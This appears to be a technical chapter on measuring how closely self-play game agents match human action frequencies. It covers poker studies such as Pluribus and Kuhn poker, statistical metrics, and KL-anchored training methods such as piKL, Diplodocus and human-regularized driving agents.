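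Go provides better evidence of how people learn from programs. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 moves by professionals before and after the release of a superhuman Go program. After the release, the professionals' moves improved significantly, especially early in the game, and matched the program's choices more often. Because Go has no hidden cards, its players can copy a single best move. The experiments suggest that people find it much harder to copy a probability, as poker players have to. A similar study of poker would need records from the same stakes before and after solvers became common, and enough revealed cards to separate bluffs from bets with good hands.

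## Comparing an agent's action frequencies with human records

Two players can have different overall betting rates even if they would act identically in every situation, because they may not face the same situations. A fair comparison therefore starts from decisions that people actually faced and works out what the agent would have done in each. The procedure is:

1. Choose the situations before looking at the results. In Kuhn poker, one situation might be holding the Queen and facing a bet. In a large game most information sets appear only once in the records, so researchers have to group similar ones.
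2. Match the conditions: the rules, the number of players, the chips each player starts with, the stakes and the skill of the opposition.
3. Rebuild what the player knew at that moment, which means their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. Leave out anything revealed later.
4. Give the agent each situation and record its probability for every action, not just the action it happens to choose.
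5. Compare those probabilities with what people did, using games that the developers did not use to train or tune the agent.

Step 4 is easy when the agent is a single network. If the agent draws a policy from a population before each game, its action probabilities are the weighted probabilities derived earlier for mixtures. A program that searches before each move, such as Ataraxos, must run that search on every recorded position. The agent's actions and the human actions must also be sorted into the same categories. If people can bet any amount but the agent uses only two bet sizes, researchers first have to group the human bets into a few sizes.

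### Why the agent's own games answer a different question

Counting actions in games the agent has already played is simpler, but those rates also depend on its opponents. Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium strategy of calling a bet with every King, a third of Queens and no Jacks. Against someone who bets every hand, this player calls 44 per cent of bets. Against someone who bets only Kings, the player always holds a Jack or a Queen when facing a bet, and calls 17 per cent. The strategy is the same in both cases, so a comparison at each information set would show no difference.

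*Poker Arena* (2026) reports such rates for language models. Excluding forced bets, Gemini put money into 14.8 per cent of pots and GPT into 32.0 per cent. The ratio of bets and raises to calls ranged from 0.69 for Kimi to 3.34 for Grok. These figures describe play at that table, so comparing them with a human player's statistics would mix differences in strategy with differences in opponents.

Action frequencies are easier to compare with human records when they come from a player's first decision and nobody has acted before it. The opening rates in *Game Arena* come from the first player to act in two-player hold'em, so only the cards dealt vary, and human rates from games with the same blinds and stacks would be directly comparable. *Game Arena* also counts how often each model folded to an opening raise or raised again, but those rates are harder to compare because they depend on how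 much the model's opponents raised.

An agent's action frequencies in its own games show how its play would look to a spectator. Jaderberg and colleagues measured this kind of overall style when they compared agents and people in Capture the Flag. These frequencies can also reveal behaviour in positions missing from human records, since an agent may steer the game into positions that people avoid. A full comparison would also report the agent's action frequencies in positions taken from human records, and keep the two sets separate.

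### Measuring the gap

Suppose people in some situation folded 50 per cent of the time, called 30 per cent and raised 20 per cent. In the same situation, agent A folds with a probability of 40 per cent, calls with 30 per cent and raises with 30 per cent. It raises 10 percentage points more often than people did and folds 10 points less often.

Total variation distance combines the differences for all the actions. If *h*(*a*) is the human frequency of action *a* and *p*(*a*) is the agent's probability, it equals

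½ Σₐ |*h*(*a*) − *p*(*a*)|

which is (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10 here. Changing 10 per cent of the decisions would be enough to turn one set of frequencies into the other. Some papers leave out the half, which doubles the figure.

KL divergence, the measure used earlier to compare policies, depends on ratios instead. It is 0.030 when weighted by the human frequencies and calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping the agent and the humans gives 0.032, so a paper has to state which order it used. The human-weighted version is infinite if the agent never takes an action that people sometimes take.

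Both measures need many decisions from the same situation, or from a group of similar ones, to estimate the human frequencies. Log loss, the average of −log *p*(action taken) over all recorded decisions, needs only one recorded action per situation. Agent A's log loss in this example is 1.060. A perfect model of these people would score 1.030, because their choices are partly random, and the remaining 0.030 of Agent A's loss is the KL divergence.

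Top-move agreement is the share of decisions in which the person took the agent's most likely action. Agent A's most likely action is folding, and people folded half the time, so its agreement is 50 per cent. No model could score higher in this situation. Agent B folds 98 per cent of the time and also has 50 per cent agreement.

| | Fold | Call | Raise | Total variation | KL divergence | Log loss | Top-move agreement |
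|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human records | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – | – | – |
| Agent A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.030 | 1.060 | 50% |
| Agent B | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.48 | 1.283 | 2.313 | 50% |

Log loss separates the two agents because, in the other half of the decisions, B gave only a 1 per cent chance to each action that people took. Top-move agreement suits games where most positions have one good move, but in poker it can favour an agent that never mixes its actions.

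A calibration curve compares the probabilities an agent gives an action with how often people take it. Suppose an agent gave raising a probability of about 10 per cent in 1,000 decisions, 30 per cent in another 1,000 and 60 per cent in a third 1,000, and people raised in 10, 20 and 45 per cent of them. The first probability matches human play, but the agent raises more than people do in the other two groups, where it raises most often. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor predictor. People raised in 25 per cent of these decisions overall, so a model that predicted 25 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one situation from another. Log loss would reveal this, because it would be higher than for a calibrated model that did distinguish them.

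### When matching frequencies mislead

A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors in order throws each a third of the time, so the total variation distance between their overall frequencies and those of an agent that chooses evenly at random is zero. But anyone who spots the cycle can win every game. The distance rises to 2/3 when the throws are grouped by the player's previous throw. A comparison of repeated games should therefore include at least the previous move and its result as part of the situation.

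A large gap can also occur when neither player is making a mistake. In Kuhn poker, suppose a person playing first bluffs with 30 per cent of Jacks and an agent bluffs with 10 per cent. Both are playing an equilibrium strategy if the person also bets 90 per cent of Kings and calls with 63 per cent of Queens after checking, while the agent's figures are 30 and 43 per cent. It is useful to check whether each player's rates together form an equilibrium strategy, or how much each player would lose to a best response. A gap in the second player's bluffing rate is easier to interpret, because equilibrium allows only one rate.

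Larger games may have the same ambiguity. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) analyses a simplified no-limit poker game in which several standard rules for choosing among equilibria still leave infinitely many. Two training runs of the same program could therefore settle on different bluffing rates, so a comparison with people should cover several runs.

Pooling players creates another false match. If half the players in a sample call with 10 per cent of their Queens and the other half with 60 per cent, the average is 35 per cent. An agent that calls 35 per cent of the time matches the average exactly, but its rate is 25 percentage points away from every player's. Predicting each player's own rate, instead of 35 per cent for everyone, lowers the log loss from 0.647 to 0.499. The poker players' average calling rate in the blind-stealing experiment hid the same problem on a smaller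 scale. Pooling also gives more weight to people who play more hands, so the average over hands can differ from the average over players.

### Bluffs that nobody sees

Records of folded hands often omit the cards, which can bias an estimated bluffing rate in either direction. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker plays an equilibrium strategy and bets 400 times, with 100 Jacks and 300 Kings, so that a quarter of the bets are bluffs. The second player calls two thirds of the bluffs, because they hold a King half the time when the first player has a Jack. They call only a sixth of the bets made with a King. The record therefore shows the cards for about 67 bluffs and 50 good hands.

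A researcher who looks only at those showdowns will conclude that 57 per cent of bets are bluffs, while one who divides the 67 visible bluffs by all 400 bets will get 17 per cent. The true figure is 25 per cent, and a larger sample reduces neither error. In real poker, a player who loses at showdown can often discard the hand without showing it, so some called bluffs are hidden too.

Missing cards also prevent the comparison, since an agent can't choose an action without knowing its own hand. The Poker Hand History (PHH) format from *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* stores unseen cards as question marks. In the paper's sample hand, from a 2019 tournament, question marks replace the cards of two of the four players. With such records, researchers can still count how often people bet in a public situation, but they can't separate bluffs from good hands without making assumptions about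 the missing cards. Records that include every card avoid this problem, and they can come from a laboratory, a cooperative website or a match that its organisers published in full.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

Even with complete records, small gaps take a lot of data to establish. Suppose an agent raises 33 per cent of the time and people raise 28 per cent. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap), the number of decisions needed from each side is roughly

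(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.33 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.72] / (0.33 − 0.28)²

or about 1,300. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number. Querying the agent's exact probabilities removes the chance variation on its side, which cuts the requirement to about 700 human decisions and none from the agent's own games. A large gap is much cheaper to find: about 75 decisions from each side are enough to tell 5 per cent from 20.

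These figures assume that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are not. If players' true rates typically differ from the average by about 10 points, then 100 decisions from each of 13 players carry about as much information about the general rate as 220 decisions from 220 different people. The number of players can therefore matter more than the number of hands.

Distance measures have a related flaw, because sampling error can only raise them above zero. If people choose between two actions equally often and the agent's probabilities are exactly right, the measured total variation distance will still average 0.04 across samples of 100 human decisions. A researcher who tests 100 situations separately at the 5 per cent level should also expect about five statistically significant differences even if the agent and the people play identically.

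### Pluribus and the professionals

Pluribus, the six-player poker program from 2019, is the best-known case in which observers compared a self-play program's habits with those of experts. It learned without human games, so it developed any habits it shares with people independently. For example, both Pluribus and professionals generally avoid limping, which means entering a pot by calling the big blind instead of raising, except from the small blind, where the player has already paid half the price of a call. Pluribus limped from other positions early in training but gradually stopped.

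Pluribus differed most clearly from human players in its use of the "donk bet", a once-scorned play in which a player opens the betting in a new round after only calling in the previous one. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) reports that Pluribus did this far more often than the professionals it beat. Michael Gagliano, who played against it, said that humans don't make some of its plays, especially its bet sizes. Darren Elias thought its main strength was mixing its actions truly at random and consistently, which people try to do but mostly can't.

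These claims are all qualitative. The university gives no donk-bet rate for Pluribus or the professionals, so the size of the difference is unknown. They played under the same rules at the same tables, which removes many of the usual mismatches, but Pluribus may have reached the relevant situations with different cards.

Such impressions can depend on the form of the game. Claudico, an earlier program for two-player no-limit hold'em, limped with close to 10 per cent of its hands, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). It seems to have profited from those hands, although poker manuals treated limping as a beginner's error. This need not conflict with Pluribus's results, because the small blind acts first in two-player hold'em, so any limp comes from the one position where Pluribus kept the option. Claudico also made bets of a tenth of the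 pot and sometimes bet 20,000 chips into a pot of 500, while people mostly bet between half the pot and the full pot. Apart from the limping rate, these are also descriptions, with no matching human frequencies.

### What the published hands contain

Anyone can check the claims about Pluribus because its 10,000 match hands are public. To measure donk bets, a researcher would find every case in which a player called the last bet of one round and could bet first in the next, then count how often Pluribus and each professional bet. If Pluribus had this opportunity in one hand out of 50, the match would provide 200 cases. That would be enough to confirm a difference as large as 5 per cent versus 20 per cent, but far too few to confirm a gap of 5 percentage points.

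The Pluribus match, in which every player began each hand with 100 big blinds, accounts for nearly all of the 10,088 hands that accompany *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*. The rest include 83 televised hands from one day of a 2023 tournament with a $50,000 entry fee, in which players had unequal stacks and played several kinds of poker. Pooling the two sources to get a "human" rate would therefore break the rule about matching conditions. According to the PHH documentation, software checked the files by rebuilding each hand step by step, writing it out again and comparing the result with the original. This check shows that the format loses nothing, though it can't detect errors in the source records.

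Other famous matches have no public hand records to check. Libratus, Pluribus's two-player predecessor, played 120,000 hands against four professionals, but *Playing the Player* (2025) notes that Libratus's developers never released them.

Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, used the Pluribus hands to compare decisions to play or fold before the flop. They had 9,933 decisions by Pluribus and 49,665 by the professionals. Pluribus folded about 74 per cent of the time and the professionals about 73 per cent. Because the files include folded cards, the researchers could use a neural network to estimate every hand's chance of winning. They then sorted the decisions by whether playing or folding was better. The fold rates below are calculated from their rounded figures.

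| Estimated best choice | Pluribus folded | Professionals folded |
|---|---|---|
| Play, whatever the player's attitude to risk | 52% | 47% |
| Depends on attitude to risk | 76% | 74% |
| Fold, whatever the player's attitude to risk | 82% | 80% |

Pluribus folded slightly more in every group. The overall rates are closer because, by this estimate, Pluribus more often held hands worth playing. If it had faced the professionals' mix of decisions, it would have folded about 76 per cent of the time, so matching the situations widens the gap from about 1 point to 3. Rounding alone could change these figures by about a point.

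The grouping is shaky, however. The network predicted wins with 58 per cent accuracy. A six-player hand usually has one winner, so always predicting a loss would be right about 83 per cent of the time, unless the researchers had balanced their test data. The network also took the player's identity as an input, so it could rate the same cards in the same seat differently for Pluribus and for a professional. The human figures pool 13 people, and some of their names may be mixed up in the files. The results support little more than the loose statement that Pluribus entered pots about as often as the professionals did.

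Haaf and colleagues also found that Pluribus folded 8 percentage points more often after losing a hand than after an uneventful one, which they interpret as a change of style in response to the loss. This interpretation is doubtful because Pluribus did not adapt its strategy during the match. The paper describes the hands as training data, but they come from the match, and Pluribus had already learned through self-play. The difference more likely comes from seat position. Seats rotate after every hand, and players lose large pots more often from some seats than from others, so the mix of positions after a loss differs from the mix after an uneventful hand. If a method detects "tilt" (reckless play after a setback) in a program with a fixed strategy, its findings about people's reactions to losses also need caution.

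### The behaviour test in RSD-Poker

A September 2026 test on real hands shows that agreement and log loss can diverge. In *RSD-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) mainly study how to make small, safe adjustments to an existing poker policy. In an appendix, they also predict the recorded actions of human players from public information, excluding the opponents' cards and everything that happened later. They fitted action frequencies on 256 recorded decisions and tested them on another 256, with no group of players appearing in both sets.

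| Predictor | Agreement with recorded action | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| General starting estimate | 50.39% | 0.978 |
| Fitted to recorded frequencies | 50.39% | 0.961 |
| Fitted, nearly all probability on the top action | 50.39% | 2.295 |

Each predictor was right 129 times out of 256, probably because all three named the same action every time. The third's log loss is exactly what a predictor would score by giving its most likely action 98 per cent and two others 1 per cent each, like agent B above. Giving three actions equal probability would score 1.099, so the best of the three predicts people only a little better than that. Fitting the frequencies did increase agreement on a separate label attached to the 103 raises, from zero to 82 per cent.

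The test is small, and its decisions come from only four groups of players. Even if those decisions were independent, the 95 per cent interval for agreement would run from about 44 to 57 per cent. More importantly, the test compares human records only with simple baselines, not with a self-play agent, so it does not show how closely self-play resembles human poker.

Hu and colleagues also compare policies with a computed "teacher" policy in 24 poker situations. A policy that always takes the teacher's most likely action matches its top choice every time but has a KL divergence of 5.92. A policy that mixes the teacher's probabilities with a small amount of uniform random choice has the same top choices, with a divergence of only 0.013.

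*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* reports results for language models given written rules based on a solver's strategy. With the rules, the models' average distance from the solver's probabilities fell from 0.211 to 0.100, and agreement on the most likely action rose from 57.2 to 76.1 per cent. These gains measure closeness to a computed strategy, so they don't show that the models became more like people. The models may have become less like people, since human play, according to the paper, leans heavily toward pure strategies. Hand histories can make human play look purer than it is, because a situation that occurs once leaves a single action in the record even if the player was mixing.

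A comparison in Stratego could usefully start by testing players' impression that Ataraxos favours a back corner for its flag. Both players arrange their pieces before seeing any of their opponent's, so the agent and human players face the same decision. The 20 games against Pim Niemeijer are too few for this test. If Ataraxos had used a back corner in 10 of them, its true rate could still be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. But its developers could generate thousands of setups from the finished network, so the only limit would be the number of recorded human setups.

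## Fitting self-play agents to human frequencies

The simplest way to bring an agent's frequencies closer to human ones is to adjust a single number, the temperature of a quantal response. A higher temperature makes the agent choose worse actions more often. Developers can estimate the temperature from recorded human choices and use it in the agent.

### Estimating a temperature

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the model and fitted it to experiments by maximum likelihood. This method picks the temperature that makes the recorded choices most probable. If people chose action *a* in situation *s* a total of *n*(*s*, *a*) times, the fit maximises

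Σ *n*(*s*, *a*) log π_α(*a* | *s*)

where π_α is the logit response at temperature α. This is the same as minimising the log loss.

Suppose people bluff 40 per cent of the time in a situation where bluffing earns 0.1 chips less than checking. A logit response with temperature α gives bluffing log-odds of −0.1/α. The log-odds of 40 per cent are −0.405, so a temperature of 0.247 reproduces the human rate. Suppose people also make a one-chip mistake 10 per cent of the time in a second situation. At a temperature of 0.247, the model predicts that mistake only 1.7 per cent of the time, and matching the human rate would take a temperature of 0.455. If the records contain equal numbers of the two decisions, the best single temperature is 0.445, which predicts rates of 44 and 10 per cent. This is close to the temperature that fits the second situation alone, because the predicted rate of the larger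 mistake is much more sensitive to temperature.

The fit also needs a value for each action, which depends on what the opponents do. In *The missing manual*, Bland and Turocy (2024) compare two ways to get this value. The first solves for the whole equilibrium at each candidate temperature and compares it with the recorded choices. The second calculates what each action would have earned against the opponents' recorded choices, without solving for an equilibrium.

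The two methods can give very different results on the same data. The tutorial *Doing statistical game theory* repeats one of McKelvey and Palfrey's fits for a lopsided version of matching pennies. The first player earns 1.11 for matching on one side of the coin and 0.28 for matching on the other, while the second player earns 1.11 for any mismatch. The table shows how often each player chose the side with the larger prize.

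| | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Human choices | 52.7% | 36.6% |
| Best-fitting quantal response equilibrium | 61.6% | 38.3% |

The fitted model is much closer than Nash equilibrium to the second player's frequencies, but it is off by about 9 percentage points for the first player. Its temperature is 0.54. (The tutorial reports the reciprocal, 1.85, as economists usually do.) The error arises because the model uses one temperature for both players. Applied to the same frequencies, the second method, which takes the opponents' actual play as given, yields a temperature of 2.1 for the first players and 0.11 for the second players.

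Researchers have also looked for a temperature that works across many games. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports a single value, 1.05 in the reciprocal form, that best fits a set of two-player, two-action experiments. But *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), which uses 93,460 human decisions, finds that models predict better when a neural network adjusts their parameters, such as the amount of noise, to each game.

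The more flexible a model is, the less informative a good fit is. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without further restrictions on the random errors, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any frequencies in any one-shot game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, had already answered an earlier version of this criticism by restricting how players may respond to payoffs, for example by requiring them to choose better actions more often. The logit version satisfies these restrictions, so it can fail a test like the one above.

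A logit response splits evenly between equally good actions at any temperature, so it cannot represent a preference between them. The poker players in the blind-stealing experiment called at a rate that made betting a king about as good as folding it, yet they bet about 66 per cent of their kings. To copy a habit like this, an agent needs information about which actions people favour as well as what those actions earn.

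### Adding an anchor policy

An anchor policy supplies that information. Developers first train a network to imitate human moves by minimising its log loss on recorded games. They then freeze this network, whose probabilities are written τ(*a*) below, and look for the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(*a*)*q*(*a*) − λ Σₐ π(*a*) log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]

The first sum is the policy's average value. The second is its KL divergence from the anchor, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, add a multiplier μ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative for each action to zero:

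*q*(*a*) − λ log[π(*a*)/τ(*a*)] − λ − μ = 0

Solving for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(*q*(*a*)/λ)

The agent starts from the human probabilities, which serve as the anchor, and shifts them toward actions that earn more. If the anchor gives every action equal probability, the rule becomes the logit response at temperature λ, so temperature fitting is a special case of anchoring.

In the bluffing example, the human odds of bluffing are 0.4 to 0.6, and the rule multiplies them by exp(−0.1/λ).

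| λ | Agent bluffs | Average cost of its bluffs, chips | KL divergence from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 19.7% | 0.020 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0.510 |

An agent keeps making human mistakes that lower its expected payoff by much less than λ, and almost stops making those that lower it by several times λ. Since λ is measured in the same units as the payoffs, a value from one game means little in another.

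This example uses fixed values, but in a real game they depend on the opponents, and an agent that bluffs less will soon face opponents who call less. Developers therefore have to apply the rule inside self-play or search, where the values and policies change together.

### piKL in four games

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested anchored search in chess, Go, Hanabi and a version of Diplomacy without messages. In Diplomacy, seven players compete to control a map of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them together, and they usually need one another's support to advance.

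The method for simultaneous moves is called piKL. All the players repeatedly choose actions using the anchored rule, with values averaged over the previous rounds, and the agent plays its average policy. In a two-player zero-sum game with one simultaneous decision, neither player can then gain more than λ log(1/τ_min) by deviating, where τ_min is the smallest probability the anchor gives any action. If λ is 0.01 and τ_min is 1 per cent, this limit is 0.046. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it, so there is no finite limit.

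In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an ordinary search method that has a similar effect when a human imitation network guides it. The table compares imitation alone with anchored search, at a setting where the search predicts human moves about as well as imitation does, or better.

| Game | Human moves predicted by imitation | With anchored search | Effect of search on strength |
|---|---|---|---|
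| Chess, players rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | Scored 88% against imitation |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | Scored 88% against imitation |
| Diplomacy | – | About the same as imitation | 21% of the points against six imitation agents, where an equal share is 14% |
| Hanabi, online players | 63.6% | About the same | Average team score rose from 8.8 to 15.2 |

These percentages measure top-move agreement, which is a poor guide to frequencies. Search also lowered the log loss, from 1.440 to 1.418 in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go, so it brought the whole distribution of moves closer to human play. This is probably because people plan ahead, and a network that only imitates them doesn't do so explicitly. In chess games between players rated 1900–1999, search improved prediction by 0.8 percentage points when each player had three minutes, and by about 2 points when they had fifteen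 minutes plus extra time for each move.

Programs trained purely by self-play predicted human moves much less accurately. Three versions of KataGo matched 35 to 43 per cent of the professionals' Go moves, and DORA, a Diplomacy agent, matched 29 per cent of human orders.

The trade-off between strength and human likeness is clearest in the Hanabi results. Scores run from 0 to 25, so the useful values of λ are larger than in the other games.

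| λ | Human moves predicted | Average score of two such agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | About the same as imitation | 15.2 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

When λ is between 0.5 and 10, an agent can become more human-like only by scoring less. Outside that range, the two goals conflict little or not at all. Going from imitation alone to λ = 10 nearly doubles the score without measurably worsening prediction. Removing the anchor worsens both. The search assumes that the partner follows the imitation policy, which is badly wrong when neither player has an anchor.

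A weak anchor also helped in Diplomacy, where players need allies and an agent benefits from expecting others to act like people. With λ at 0.001, the agent took 52.7 per cent of the points against six imitation agents, compared with 46.5 per cent for the same search without an anchor. The anchored agent also predicted human orders better.

These experiments don't show how anchoring would affect bluffing in poker. Chess and Go have no hidden information, Hanabi players are on the same team, and the Diplomacy search looked only one turn ahead. Jacob and colleagues left games in which players make a series of decisions with hidden information to later work.

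### Diplodocus and a mixture of player types

A single λ gives every modeled player the same sensitivity to how much a mistake hurts their result. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) replaces it with a range of values, each representing a type of player. The higher a player's λ, the closer they stay to the human anchor and the less they pursue the best result.

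The bluff costs 0.1 chips, and people make it 40 per cent of the time. A player with λ = 0.1 makes it 20 per cent of the time, and an equal mixture of players with λ of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 makes it 19 per cent of the time. If the same bluff cost a full chip, the single type would make it only 0.003 per cent of the time and the mixture 6.6 per cent. The mixture allows for occasional large mistakes without predicting too many small ones.

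Bakhtin and colleagues used this model both in self-play training and in the search before each move. Their agent, Diplodocus, treated the other players as a mixture of types but usually played with a λ of only 0.0001. On the first turn it used 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more human-like.

Diplodocus kept its human anchor fixed throughout training, and one version became much stronger while its network still predicted human orders well. Without an anchor, another agent that started from human imitation networks moved away from human play as training continued.

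The researchers then organised 200 games with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six anonymous humans and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The ranks below are by Elo rating among the 43 participants, human and agent, who played at least five games.

| Agent | Rank | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 |
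| Agent trained to beat an imitation of human play | 6 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA, self-play without human data | 32 | 13% ± 3 |

The two Diplodocus agents were trained with different player types, and those used for the "High" version were closer to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the error margins are too large to show that either Diplodocus agent was better than the best humans, or clearly better than the third agent. The gap to DORA is much larger, which supports using human data in this game.

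The tournament measured how well Diplodocus played against people and didn't test whether it chose actions at human frequencies. A λ of 0.0001 pulled the agent's own moves only very weakly toward the anchor. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all named a Diplodocus agent as the one they'd most like to cooperate with. An agent can therefore be a good partner for people by predicting them well, without copying their mistakes.

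In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which combined anchored planning with a language model to play Diplomacy with messages. Other researchers applied the idea to driving. A 2024 project trained on 200 traffic scenes and took five days to simulate 140 million steps, and a 2025 project used a much larger imitation model as its anchor. Faster simulators have since made it possible to study how little human data an anchor needs.

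### Driving with 30 minutes of human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained agents to drive in simulated traffic scenes built from Waymo's recordings of real roads. The scenes last nine seconds and contain up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each agent sees only nearby road segments and other road users within 50 metres, and doesn't know where the others are going. It earns a point for reaching its destination and loses one for colliding or leaving the road.

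The researchers trained imitation networks on amounts of human driving ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours. Each network then served as the anchor for a new agent, which learned by PPO self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. Self-play training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. The researchers tested the best agents on 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user followed its recorded path.

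| Human data in the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Arrived with no collision and without leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchored agent caused a third as many collisions as the plain self-play agent. But it left the road more than twice as often, and its overall success rate hardly changed. Its collisions were also less severe. About 2 per cent changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent for plain self-play.

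In plain self-play, the KL divergence between agent and anchor rose throughout training, even after the agent had learned to drive well. With the penalty it stayed low, and both agents ended up about equally good at reaching their destinations. Plain self-play can thus keep moving away from human behaviour without becoming much more successful. The low divergence is expected, since training penalises it directly. It also measures closeness to the anchor rather than to people.

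Comparisons with the recordings are better evidence. A standard realism score compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects with those in real traffic. Plain self-play scored 0.680, and the agent with 30 minutes of data scored 0.725. More data didn't raise the score further, which Cornelisse and colleagues attribute to the quality of the anchor. The agent also drove at a more human pace. Its average distance ahead of or behind the human driver's position along the route fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6.

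A pure imitation model trained on 52 days of data had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes. In chess, by contrast, anchored search beat imitation at both prediction and strength. Small anchors and a reward that favours arriving quickly may limit the driving agents' realism.

Replayed traffic is a limited substitute for people because it can't react. A recorded car won't brake for the agent or take advantage of its hesitation, and may drive into it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore report at-fault collisions separately from the total, counting those in which the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The anchor's advantage is smaller when all collisions are counted. The rate is then 2.0 per cent with the anchor and 30 minutes of data, and 2.7 per cent with plain self-play. Agents can also overfit to replayed traffic. Those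 trained directly against it caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent with copies of themselves.

Many of the recorded scenes also require little interaction. In the 200 scenes where the paths crossed most often, the at-fault rate was 2.6 per cent with 30 minutes of data and 4.9 per cent for plain self-play. The anchor still helps in these scenes, but the agent fails far more often than the main result suggests. Nobody has yet tested these agents with human drivers.

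### The direction of the penalty

KL divergence changes when the two policies swap places. piKL weights the differences by the agent's own probabilities, while Cornelisse and colleagues weight them by the anchor's. With the anchor's weights, the best policy no longer follows the exponential rule. For a single decision it is

π(*a*) = λτ(*a*) / (μ − *q*(*a*))

where μ is the number, larger than every action's value, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

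In the bluffing example, this version gives bluffing rates of 37.7, 22.5 and 3.8 per cent at λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The first two are close to piKL's 37.6 and 19.7 per cent, but the last is over a thousand times piKL's 0.003 per cent. Weighting by the anchor keeps the agent from dropping any human habit completely, while weighting by the agent penalizes dropping a habit only lightly but heavily penalizes adopting an action people almost never take.

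An anchor-weighted penalty suits frequency matching because it equals the agent's extra log loss on moves drawn from the anchor. It also preserves rare blunders better than piKL's penalty does. Suppose people make a mistake costing a full point 1 per cent of the time, and λ is 0.1. An agent with the anchor-weighted penalty would make it about once in 1,100 decisions, and one with piKL's penalty about once in two million. Jacob and colleagues found that the choice of penalty made little difference in their experiments, but it could matter a lot in a game where one blunder decides the result.

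### Fitting a skill level or a single player

Developers can fit an anchor to players at a particular skill level. The chess experiments used Maia, a set of networks that imitate online players in different rating groups, each trained on roughly 10 million games. Adding search improved prediction by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, by 0.5 at 1500 and by 1.1 at 1900. Predictions for the strongest group were also best with a weaker pull toward the anchor than for the other groups. Stronger players seem to respond to smaller differences in value, so both the anchor and λ should depend on skill.

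An anchor trained on a group's games may not play at the group's level. The weakest Maia network can play better than the people it imitates when it favours its most likely moves, because different players make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The strongest network plays hundreds of Elo points below its group, apparently because imitation alone doesn't reproduce the players' planning.

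Few individuals have played enough recorded games to train a personal network. An approach that needs less data would keep the group's anchor and estimate a personal λ by maximum likelihood. In the bluffing example, someone who bluffs 25 per cent of the time has a λ of 0.144. But no positive λ fits a player who bluffs 50 per cent of the time, because the rule can only shift predicted play from the group's 40 per cent toward the better action. A personal λ can describe how carefully someone avoids mistakes, but a player with unusual preferences needs a different anchor.

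### How an anchored agent can still be wrong

An imitation network learns only from situations that people reached, but self-play can lead an agent into situations they never reached. The penalty still applies there, even though the anchor's probabilities may be little more than guesses. At λ = 0.1, an anchor that wrongly favours one action by nine to one can outweigh an advantage of up to 0.22 for the other. Such errors are more likely with small datasets. On its own, the 30-minute driving anchor completed only 37 per cent of test scenes without a collision or leaving the road, so self-play had to correct much of its behaviour.

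In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) reverse the usual order to reduce this problem. They first train a network by self-play across many kitchen layouts in the cooking game Overcooked, then continue training it on human games. The network can already cook by then, so it can learn from the human data how people depart from good play. They report that this takes far less human data and works better in new layouts, although they tested it with simulated users instead of people. The method has no penalty to keep the model close to either policy, and the same group suggests using such a model as a better anchor.

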